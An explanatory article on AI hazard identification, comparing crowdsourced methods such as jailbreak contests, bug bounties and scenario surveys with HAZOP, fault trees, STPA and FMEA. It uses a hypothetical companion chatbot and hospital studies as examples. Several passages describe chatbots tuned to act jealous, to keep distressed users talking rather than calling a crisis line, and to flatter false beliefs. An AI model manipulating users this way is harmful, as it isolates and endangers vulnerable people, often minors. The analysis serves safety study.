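# Can open crowdsourcing surface AI hazards that structured expert analysis misses?

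## What counts as finding an AI hazard, and who looks for one?

Hazard identification is the part of safety work in which people try to list the ways a system could hurt someone, ideally before any harm occurs. Engineers have long done this for chemical plants and military equipment, and companies that build AI systems and the outside groups that evaluate them now do it too. Some have a small team of experts apply a set method to one part of the system at a time. Others open the search to many people by running public contests, paying outsiders for reports of flaws, or asking ordinary users to imagine what might go wrong. Whether the crowd finds hazards that the experts miss matters to anyone with a limited safety budget. Published studies seldom try both approaches on the same AI system, so the answer has to be partly inferred, and the terminology adds to the difficulty.

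### Hazards, harms and a companion chatbot

A hypothetical phone app sells companionship. It meets the definition in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a state law on such products, because it gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A language model writes the replies. Users pick a character or write their own, which they can publish for others to talk to, as people do on Character.ai, an example platform in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025). The app keeps a memory of earlier conversations and messages users who have stayed away for a day. A filter checks replies for sexual and violent content, and a crisis-line number appears when a user mentions suicide. Most users are adults, but some are minors, and some of those minors gave a false birth date when they signed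 up.

That last detail matters under the California law. An operator must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. This duty doesn't cover a 15-year-old who signed up as a 22-year-old.

A harm is the damage itself. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) measures it against two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. For example, if a chatbot that acts jealous discourages a user from seeing other people and the user ends up isolated, the isolation counts as harm when a better-designed companion would not have caused it. The comparison is useful because many people are presumably lonely before they start using such an app, so a user's loneliness alone doesn't show that the app caused it.

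A hazard is an earlier state of the system that can lead to harm when circumstances are unfavourable. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to hazard analysis for AI, takes a very similar definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In the app, one hazard is that the chatbot carries on a possessive romance with a minor whom it treats as an adult. This may cause no harm for weeks, until the user falls out with a friend and has only the chatbot left to talk to.

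A failure mode is a particular way in which a system or one of its parts goes wrong. For example, the age check might accept a false birth date, or the crisis-line number might fail to appear because the user wrote in slang. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody could exploit on purpose. An example is a gap in the filter that lets a stranger publish a sexual character to every user, including minors.

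A hazard can exist even when no part has broken and nobody has attacked the system. For example, an app that acts jealous may keep people talking, and it is working as intended if the developer tuned it to do that.

Usage in the field is less consistent than this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference it gives is that safety engineers prefer "hazard" and security professionals prefer "vulnerability". The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also treats the two as equivalent. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classes a near miss as a hazard, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts it as an incident.

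This distinction matters because reporting forms depend on it. Longpre and Zhu's team compared 12 channels through which outsiders can report problems with AI systems. Of the four that belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three take vulnerabilities, one takes safety incidents, and none lists hazards in its scope. Five of the other eight list hazards. So a parent who notices the jealous chatbot before anyone is harmed may have trouble finding a developer's form that fits.

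Writers also differ on which harms count. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their most advanced systems are safe, calls it unclear which hazardous events anyone should identify in such a system. Some writers look only for catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. By that standard, the companion app has hardly any hazards. Perset and Aranda include psychological harm under harm to health, and this broader reading is the only one of much use for a product like the app.

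### Two ways of searching

In structured analysis, a team follows a set method that determines which questions it asks about which parts of a system. In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, the team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late" to each function of the design. A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. In STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, the team looks for hazards in the commands and feedback between the parts of a system, including people. If the team applies "late" to the app's crisis-line number, it has to consider what happens when the number appears an hour after the user needed it, even if nobody has complained. But the team works from a description of the app, and if that description leaves out the users who lied about their age, the team has no particular reason to think of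 them.

Open crowdsourcing starts with a call that many people outside the developer can answer, and it takes several forms. In a scenario survey, people write down how a technology might do harm. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), 156 people in the European Union each wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could damage the news environment within five years. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to learn how it does so, and some organisers open it to the public at events. A jailbreak contest is a narrower version in which entrants compete to get past a system's safeguards. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a published scope. Flaw-report forms and incident databases collect whatever users and victims send in.

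Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings its builders did not anticipate. They add that outsiders bring different expertise, independence and greater numbers. A school counsellor who tries the companion app for an hour will probably notice different things from the engineer who wrote the filter, but may not be able to report them.

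### Who may take part, and what they may report

People often confuse two meanings of "open". A project can be open to anyone rather than only to chosen experts, and its task can be open, meaning that participants may report any harm, including one that nobody has named. In a set task, the organisers name the harm and participants try to produce it.

| Exercise | Who may take part | What they may report |
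|---|---|---|
| HAZOP workshop | A chosen team of experts | Open: any harm that a guideword brings to mind |
| Jailbreak contest | Anyone who enters | Set: the organisers name the forbidden output |
| Scenario survey | Members of the public, often a recruited sample | Open: any harm within a broad topic |
| Bug bounty | Usually anyone | Mostly set: flaws of any kind, provided they fall within the scope |

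The HAZOP workshop is the most regimented of the four exercises, but it is still an open task because participants can give any answer to its fixed questions. A bounty works in roughly the opposite way, since researchers can look anywhere and the scope determines afterwards which findings count. Google's programme, as Longpre and colleagues describe it, defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them, and sends reports of content violations to other channels.

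Experts can also work on set tasks. Bengio and colleagues distinguish red-teaming in which domain experts probe a single domain from open-ended red-teaming that looks for new risk factors.

Keeping the two dimensions separate changes how one interprets results. Suppose a thousand people enter a jailbreak contest on the companion app and find only familiar kinds of forbidden content. This wouldn't show that crowds don't find new hazards, because forbidden content is what the contest rules called for. The contest also differs from a HAZOP workshop in both people and task, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to either one alone.

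The choice of target further limits which hazards people look for. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in the model and overlooks problems that arise from interactions between models, users and their surroundings. In a contest focused on the app's replies, entrants would have no reason to examine the message the app sends to bring back a user who has been away for a day.

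### How to compare two searches

Counting findings requires deciding when two reports describe the same hazard. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) examines the hazard lists that two contractors drew up while competing for the same British military contract. One list had "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level", and the safety auditors matched them without much trouble. Elsewhere, one contractor had grouped together a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, where the other had written "Human error". These could count as one hazard or three. The companion app raises the same problem. "Fosters dependence" and "sulks when the user mentions a friend" could be two findings, or one finding at two levels of detail. Counting them as two can make a search look twice as productive.

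With that settled, as far as it can be, the yield of a search is the number of distinct valid hazards it finds for a stated effort. Two ratios go with it:

validity = real problems reported ÷ all problems reported

coverage = real problems reported ÷ all real problems that exist

Usability researchers, who look for the places where people get stuck on a website, use the same ratios and call the second one thoroughness. In *Applying User Testing Data to UEM Performance Metrics* (2004), Chattratichart and Brodie had students inspect a shopping centre's website with a standard checklist, then compared their reports with the problems that actual users ran into. As a group, the students found about two thirds of the users' problems (a thoroughness of 0.65), but nearly three quarters of their reports matched nothing the users had experienced (a validity of 0.28).

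Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real problems. Chattratichart and Brodie point out that user tests miss problems too, so a real problem that the tests missed looks like a false alarm. A developer makes the same mistake by rejecting a report about the companion app because no user has complained yet. (Safety engineers sometimes use "validity" differently. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested it against records of actual accidents.) Coverage is even harder to measure because nobody has a full list of hazards. Any figure for it is an estimate, based for instance on how much two independent searches overlap.

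Severity is how bad the resulting harm could be, and competent people rate it differently. The two contractors had 35 hazards in common at the end of the study. They gave 23 of them the same severity, but for two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between their designs explained part of the disagreement; for example, one used more toxic materials. Novelty is whether the developer already knew of the hazard. Outsiders can rarely check this because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, developers know which safety problems came up during development but leave much of that information undisclosed. Cost per valid finding is the total cost divided by the number of valid findings. The total must include triage, the work of sorting reports into valid and invalid, new and duplicate, urgent and minor.

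A method can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the companion app has 50 hazards. A weekend jailbreak contest costs $50,000 and brings in 2,000 entries, of which 1,500 show the chatbot producing something forbidden, so validity is high, at 75%. But the 1,500 are variations on five hazards, all already on the developer's list, so coverage is 10%, novelty is zero and each hazard cost $10,000 to find. A scenario survey costs $15,000, including triage, and brings in 300 stories. Only 45 describe something the app could actually do, so validity is just 15%. Those 45 describe 15 distinct hazards, six of them new to the developer, so coverage is 30% and each hazard cost $1,000. The contest may still do better on severity if one of its five hazards is the chatbot encouraging a suicidal user.

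Both of those searches are open to the public. Different numbers would reverse the cost comparison, but there is reason to expect low coverage from the contest in particular. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, adopts a list of 13 categories of harmful behaviour that includes general content risks, such as hate speech and self-harm, and risks specific to relationships, such as manipulation and control. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) describes companion harm as developing over many exchanges, through the interaction between what a vulnerable user discloses and how the chatbot responds. A contest that scores one reply at a time can therefore collect many examples of general content risks but very few of manipulation.

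Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low. Red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and their results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Standardised tests give no firmer assurance. The same review cites a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Good benchmark scores would therefore be weak evidence that a companion app, which is marketed on its warmth, is safe.

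## How do HAZOP, fault trees and STPA find hazards?

HAZOP, fault trees and STPA all break the question "what could go wrong?" into smaller ones that a team can work through in order. Each method draws its questions from a different source, so each tends to find different hazards. The companion app can serve as a test case for all three, though the worksheet entries, probabilities and control loops given for it are invented for illustration.

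### Guidewords

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, as a team brainstorming technique from the 1960s. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), HAZOP assumes that risk events begin with a deviation from what the designers or operators intended, so the team first writes down what a function is supposed to do. It then applies each guideword to that statement, asks whether the resulting deviation could happen, and records the cause, the consequence and any safeguard before moving on.

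*Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) shows a real worksheet for a robot that helps patients stand up. The analysts took a condition that should hold before the patient rises and applied the guide words "no" and "other than" to it. They identified a possible fall, caused by the robot upsetting the patient's balance. They numbered the hazard, attached a recommendation, and kept a separate list of assumptions for domain experts to confirm.

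For the companion app, the team might choose the crisis-line feature, which is intended to show a local crisis number as soon as a user mentions suicide.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The number never appears | The user writes in slang that the detector doesn't recognise | A user in crisis sees only the character's reply | Regular updates from people who know the slang |
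| Late | The number appears an hour later | The detector checks messages in batches to save money | The user has already closed the app | A check on every message as it arrives |
| Other than | The number belongs to another country | The app guesses the country from the phone's language | The user calls a line that can't help | A question about location at sign-up |
| As well as | The number appears, and the character begs the user to keep talking | The developer tuned the character to prolong conversations | The user stays with the chatbot and doesn't call | A pause in the character's replies |

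In the last row, the crisis feature and the character both work as intended, but combining them causes a problem. The scenario is realistic, since *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which substitution for professional care is a recurring failure of companion apps, along with sycophancy and reinforcing negative thinking.

A HAZOP is thorough because the team applies every guideword to every function. Thirty functions and eight guidewords give 240 questions, including many that nobody would have asked unprompted. The team still has to know the answers, though. The guideword "no" prompts it to ask why the number might fail to appear, but someone in the room has to think of slang as a cause. The team also asks no questions about a function it leaves off its list. It might leave off the message to absent users, for example, because that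 message looks like marketing.

### Working up from parts, or down from one event

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start by listing a system's components, then ask how each one can fail and predict the effects, which is why *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up approach. On the app, they might note that the filter can pass a harmful reply, block a harmless one or stop running, and trace how each failure affects the user. FMEA suits single faults well, but combinations of faults are harder to see because analysts look at one component at a time.

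A fault tree runs the other way, starting from the unwanted event, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the top event. Analysts connect its causes with gates. Under an AND gate, every cause must be present for the event above to happen, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough. With invented probabilities, a small tree for the app looks like this:

- **Chatbot encourages self-harm** (AND)
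  - The user is in crisis: 0.001 of conversations
  - The chatbot writes a harmful reply: 0.02 of those conversations (OR)
    - It misreads the user's message: 0.015
    - A character written by another user steers it: 0.005
  - The filter misses the reply: 0.1 of those replies

The two causes under the OR gate add up, as long as they don't occur together. The three branches under the AND gate multiply:

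10,000,000 conversations × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 20 cases

Put another way, 10,000 of the conversations involve a user in crisis, the chatbot replies harmfully in 200 of them, and the filter lets 20 of those replies through. The tree also helps decide where to spend money. Removing every harmful character would cut the 20 cases to 15, but halving the filter's miss rate would cut them to 10.

Now suppose that the chatbot writes its harmful replies when users describe a crisis in unfamiliar slang, and that it answers in the same slang. The filter doesn't recognise the slang either, so it misses 0.8 of these replies instead of 0.1:

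10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 160 cases

Even if only a quarter of the harmful replies involve slang, the filter misses 27.5% of all harmful replies, or 55 cases. The analysts' original arithmetic was correct, but they used the filter's average miss rate when they needed its miss rate on the replies that the chatbot gets wrong. The two rates are equal only if the chatbot and the filter fail independently.

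Safety engineers know this problem well and call it common-cause failure. Ruijters and Stoelinga, who surveyed more than 150 papers on fault trees, include it among the method's qualitative analyses, and the fault tree handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists computer codes for analyzing it. Once somebody, perhaps a 15-year-old user, mentions the slang, the analysts can add it to the tree as an event that feeds both branches. Until then they calculate 20, and the diagram doesn't show that the true figure is eight times higher.

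Different analysts also draw different fault trees. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety work, Siddique (2026) expects five experienced engineers to produce five different trees for the same system, because they divide it differently and stop at different levels of detail. Siddique considers this legitimate disagreement, but it means a single tree reflects one team's view of which causes are worth including.

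### Commands and feedback

Nancy Leveson developed STPA at MIT, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a practical guide to using it. The method treats safety as a problem of controlling a system so that it stays out of dangerous states.

Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. For the companion app, these could include a user's death and lasting psychological harm. The analysts then identify hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the possessive romance with a minor. They invert each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the chatbot must not conduct a romance with a minor.

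Next, the analysts draw the control structure. Its controllers can be people, teams or software, and each issues control actions and receives feedback. In the app, managers set growth and safety targets for a product team. The product team sets the character's tuning and the rules of the age check. The age check puts each account on adult or minor settings, which limit what the model may write. Feedback travels up as birth dates, complaints and usage figures.

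The third step takes one control action at a time and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the action "put the account on minor settings", the results might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | A 15-year-old stays on adult settings |
| Provided, and causes a hazard | The app restricts a distressed adult by mistake, and a character the user relies on vanishes mid-conversation |
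| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The app restricts the account after two months of romance |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The account reverts to adult settings when the user buys a new phone |

These four resemble HAZOP guidewords, and a good HAZOP team could probably fill in much of the same table. STPA differs more from HAZOP in its last step, where analysts write loss scenarios to explain why an unsafe action would occur. A controller acts on its process model, which is the information it currently treats as true of the system. The age check's process model contains a birth date typed at sign-up, which makes the user 22. The user may have mentioned homework and teachers for weeks, but no feedback path runs from the conversation to the age check, so the account stays on adult settings even though every component works properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization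 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives as one reason to use STPA on AI that a loss can occur even when everything in the control loop operates as it should.

The analysts can then go up a level and ask why the product team hasn't added the missing path. Perhaps the team sees daily usage but no estimate of how many adult accounts belong to children. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, analysts studying human controllers commonly look for missing or delayed feedback, mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves, and errors in written procedures.

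Loss scenarios are also the least settled part of the method. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for them, partly because newcomers may get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can check scenarios for gaps. The number of scenarios is another problem. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and, with four types of scenario for each, 320 loss scenarios.

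### Are the older methods out of date?

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that HAZOP and fault trees rest on the old assumption that accidents come from components failing or from deviations in operating conditions that make components fail. This was reasonable for electromechanical equipment, but software doesn't wear out or stop at random. It typically causes a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe, and Leveson says most software-related losses stem from mistaken requirements. Many operators also now supervise automation, and they make mistakes because they are confused about what it is doing.

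Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a catalyst change and heating it with ethylbenzene, which set off unexpected reactions. An automatic system closed a discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, although they worked as designed. Designers and operators had believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

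Leveson also describes a comparison, published in 2022, on part of a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed it before it opened and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, and the HAZOP had not identified one of the contributing factors, a requirement concerning the cut-off of a gas supply valve. A separate team of qualified STPA practitioners, who did not know about the fire, then analysed the same system using only information from before it opened and found the causes. They had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

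There are good arguments for the older methods. Leveson calls HAZOP "very powerful" and acknowledges that it examines deviations as well as failures. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* allows human and software errors as events in a tree, so fault trees aren't limited to broken hardware. NASA also credits fault trees, and probabilistic risk assessment more broadly, with repeatedly uncovering weaknesses that some of the best experts had missed, including ways that several common, nearly harmless events can cause serious accidents. Fault trees also give numerical estimates, whereas an STPA of the companion app would describe how a harmful reply reaches a user but not whether to expect 20 cases or 160.

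The fertiliser study is also thin support for a general claim. It covers one system and one fire, and the people who chose it knew that a HAZOP had missed something there. Leveson lists many things that the HAZOP didn't adequately consider and has no matching list for STPA, so the study can't show which team had better coverage overall. Leveson is candid about the wider evidence: very few scientific comparisons exist, many of the published ones have weak methods, and nobody has yet compared the costs of STPA and HAZOP properly. (Some of those weaknesses probably counted against STPA, since its teams were often inexperienced.)

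For a product like the companion app, whether HAZOP finds a hazard such as jealousy depends largely on how the team states the product's intention. If the team writes "keep the user talking" as the chatbot's function, jealousy that keeps people talking is not a deviation, and the team won't find it using the guidewords, but if the team writes "support the user's wellbeing", jealousy is an obvious deviation. HAZOP analysts take the intention as given, whereas STPA analysts start from losses, which gives them a reason to question it. This seems to be the strongest part of Leveson's case as it applies to AI, because developers often tune an AI product towards a goal that can itself do harm.

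### Uses on AI systems

AI companies had published little evidence that they used any of these methods by September 2025, when Simon Mylius reviewed the question in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic way of identifying hazards. The companies may use methods they haven't published. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, it is hard to check what a hazard search has left out.

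Mylius demonstrates STPA on the oversight of an AI agent inside a company and finds possible causes of failure in people and organisational pressures as well as in software. In response to the complaint about STPA's workload, Mylius cites an example from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to a service's reliability and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The service was ordinary software, so the result may not carry over to a large language model.

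*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) follows the same pattern, inverting hazards into constraints for advanced AI. One constraint is that safeguards and oversight must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is hard to test because someone first has to measure those capabilities.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analysed a much more modest system, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that look after the trails. They turned each group's values into losses, 145 in all, and found 1,159 hazards that could lead to them. Some were useful and unexpected, such as the chatbot sending people to ecologically sensitive areas or recommending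 a trail in dangerous conditions.

The team then merged the 1,159 hazards into 50. This is the counting problem from the British military contract on a larger scale. The 50 also differ in kind. One, the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance and feedback, is really a missing safeguard. Hong and colleagues say they saw how quickly such an analysis can become unmanageable once it goes beyond severe losses. But the later steps did improve the design. The team's first monitoring plan relied on an operator watching a dashboard, and STPA led them to ask what would happen if the operator stopped checking or grew tired of alerts.

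HAZOP has been easier to adapt to harms that aren't physical. In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) redefined a deviation as a difference between a system and what its user expects, so the guideword "more" means that the user encounters more of some function or characteristic than expected. Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis tried this on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. They identified loss of privacy, dehumanisation and addiction to the robot, among other hazards, using "more", and deception and loss of trust using "opposite".

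Two of the group's hazards were missing from the usual published lists: erosion of the user's confidence, and what Menon and Rainer call lack of associative control, in which a robot changes the mental associations that a person has with an activity. The group found these without having time to go through all the guidewords. Participants thought they would have missed several of the hazards without the method, but there was no second group working without it for comparison. The participants also said that the discussion after the guidewords was the most useful part, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from discussion among five dissimilar people. Menon and Rainer have run a second workshop with school students but have not yet published its results.

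In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest applying guidewords to an argument instead of a machine. Before releasing an advanced model, a company may write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. They would apply a fixed set of guidewords to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence behind the decision, and record what the decision-maker doesn't understand. For the companion app, one such claim would be "the filter misses 10% of harmful replies", and "other than" might prompt somebody to ask about replies that aren't in standard English. Barrett and colleagues offer this only as a possible activity. They also devised tests of decision-makers' understanding but haven't yet tried them on any.

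### Language models as analysts

Structured analysis is slow and repetitive, and much of it consists of filling in tables, so it is an obvious job for a language model. Researchers have been testing this since at least 2023. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked a model for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for a simple water heater, and two analysts experienced in STPA judged the answers. Siddique reports that 64% of the responses contained something useful. Siddique also summarises a later study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

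Raeisdanaei and colleagues got far better results from GPT-4o in 2025. They gave it a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios as both correct and useful. Two things weaken this result. The braking system is a worked example from the *STPA Handbook*, so the model may have seen it in training, as the researchers acknowledge. The marking also seems lenient. The prompt included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards instead of the brakes, including one about a satellite that can't collect scientific data. The annotators still rated all 22 as correct and useful.

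Results for HAZOP were worse. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a diagram of pipes and instruments and had each produce complete worksheets. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The safeguards relied heavily on procedures and varied little. The high similarity scores plausibly reflect the standard wording that HAZOP worksheets share, since a worksheet can look right line by line while linking causes to the wrong consequences. A manager who skims the companion app's worksheet for the expected headings and phrases could likewise accept invalid scenarios.

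These models are from the GPT-4o generation, and current ones are much stronger. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used newer models and moved part of the task into software. The software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and way the action can be unsafe, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, this method listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

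The researchers also had models analyse the tool itself, and checked the output for 29 safety principles such a tool should follow. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 26 of them, while a weaker pair recovered 15. A stronger model therefore helps a good deal, although the check looked for matching text and didn't measure how many of the proposed hazards were real. Tetteh and colleagues say unguarded tools of this kind also go wrong by citing safety standards that don't exist, writing requirements too vague to test and keeping no record of how they reached a result.

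Forcing the model to fill every slot guarantees completeness only within the control structure, which the model writes freely in this tool. If the model leaves out the people who publish characters on the companion app, the software creates no slots for anything they do, and the finished analysis will still have every slot filled.

Siddique is more worried about the effect on human reviewers. An engineer who starts from an AI draft will tend to think in its categories, spend most of the time checking what is there, and doubt any hazard that the draft doesn't mention. Managers who have watched the draft appear in minutes may then cut the time for review. Siddique expects these four effects to multiply. If each left an engineer with 80% of the previous ability to find new hazards, only 41% would remain. Siddique bases these arguments on research on automation in general, and the paper's estimate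 that checking takes up 60% to 70% of reviewers' effort is not based on measurements of safety teams. But the paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks that the AI handled badly.

Siddique suggests, among other remedies, that the engineers and the model analyse the system separately and that a lead analyst then merge their lists. For the companion app, the engineers would list hazards themselves before anyone opened the model's worksheet. This takes more work than reviewing a draft, but it keeps the engineers from inheriting the model's omissions and produces two independent lists whose overlap somebody can count.

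## How much do expert teams miss, and how can anyone tell?

When two teams analyse the same system separately, any hazard that only one team lists is one the other missed. Comparing the lists therefore gives a minimum for how many hazards each team missed and, with a few assumptions, an estimate of how many neither found. Two of the most useful comparisons come from health care in London. Neither concerns an AI system, so they can suggest how much competent teams' lists tend to differ, but not how much two teams' lists would differ for a companion app.

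### Two hospital teams

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, recruited two teams of seven from a pair of teaching hospitals that shared management and antibiotic guidelines. Each team included at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams used FMEA to examine how the hospitals give vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. The teams had the same facilitators and ground rules, and examined the process between the same first and last steps.

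The teams described the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Shebl gives this as 17% of the 100 failures listed, but that total counts the shared failures twice. There were 83 different failures, and both teams found 20% of them. Each team found 34% of the failures on the other's list, which is probably the most useful figure because it measures how one competent team does against another.

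The teams' membership explains some of the difference. The team with a laboratory manager listed laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews in its description.

The teams also disagreed about which failures mattered. In FMEA, a team typically scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a priority number of up to 1,000. One team gave 12 to the failure of giving the drug to the wrong patient, and the other gave it 168. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. The first team's highest priority number was 168, and the second team gave 34 failures a number at least that high. A hospital that acted on every failure above 200 would therefore have had many to address from the second analysis but none from the first.

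Members of the same team also disagree. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that team members' scores varied considerably and that the method of combining them could change the order of priority. They suggest that teams discuss the scores until they reach a consensus, because members then at least learn where they disagree.

The multiplication is questionable too. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, give the example of two failures whose scores both multiply to 192. The first has a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8, and the second has a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first total by 64 but the second by only 24.

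### Does a different method help?

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, varied the method as well as the people. They studied a service in which pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team used SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, in which facilitators go through a process asking what would happen if each step went differently. The other team used a version of FMEA adapted for health care. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both teams worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

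The SWIFT team listed 61 risks in two hours. The FMEA team listed 72 in about five and a half hours, although it spent part of that time scoring them. Of the SWIFT team's risks, 17 had a full match on the other list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Among the FMEA team's risks, the figures were 16, 14 and 42. (They differ slightly because one team sometimes split a risk that the other had left whole.)

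The two teams' lists overlapped no more on serious risks. The FMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks that it thought needed further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including recording an incorrect dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose.

If a partial match counts as half, the FMEA team found 37% of the SWIFT team's risks, and the SWIFT team found 32% of the FMEA team's. These figures are close to the 34% in Shebl's study, where both teams used the same method. Using different methods doesn't seem to have reduced the overlap much, which suggests that much of the difference comes from who is on the team and what occurs to them that day. But both studies are small and they used different rules for matching risks, so they can't settle this.

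A little more evidence comes from the opposite arrangement, in which the same people use several methods. For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues ran three one-day workshops, one of them entirely online, each with eight or nine people from the industry. One workshop examined driverless haul trucks, another automated underground coal cutting, and the third a remotely operated coal plant. Every group used four methods in turn: a fairly loose hazard discussion, a form of FMEA, STPA, and SAfER, which examines how people would plausibly make decisions.

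Hassall and colleagues observed that each method produced similar information. This only weakly supports the idea that people matter more than methods, because a group that discussed a hazard in the morning would still remember it when using another method in the afternoon, so the lists were not independent. Much of the comparison also relies on how participants rated the methods.

Those ratings were close together, ranging from 3.70 for FMEA to 3.96 for SAfER on a five-point scale of overall effectiveness. SAfER was rated highest even though no workshop completed a SAfER analysis. Such ratings are useful for learning which methods people will accept, but participants can't mark a method down for missing hazards they never thought of.

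### Hazards on neither list

Finding out what both teams missed requires a third source of information. Shebl, Franklin and Barber used the hospitals' own records. Between January 2006 and January 2009, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents involving the two antibiotics. Thirteen were of kinds that the FMEA teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved a prescription for the wrong route into the body, and seven were omitted doses, in which the patient didn't get the drug when it was due.

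Neither team had listed omitted doses, which were the most common kind of incident in the records. The 14 health professionals presumably knew that doses get missed. Perhaps missed doses seemed too ordinary to mention, or each team assumed that another item covered them.

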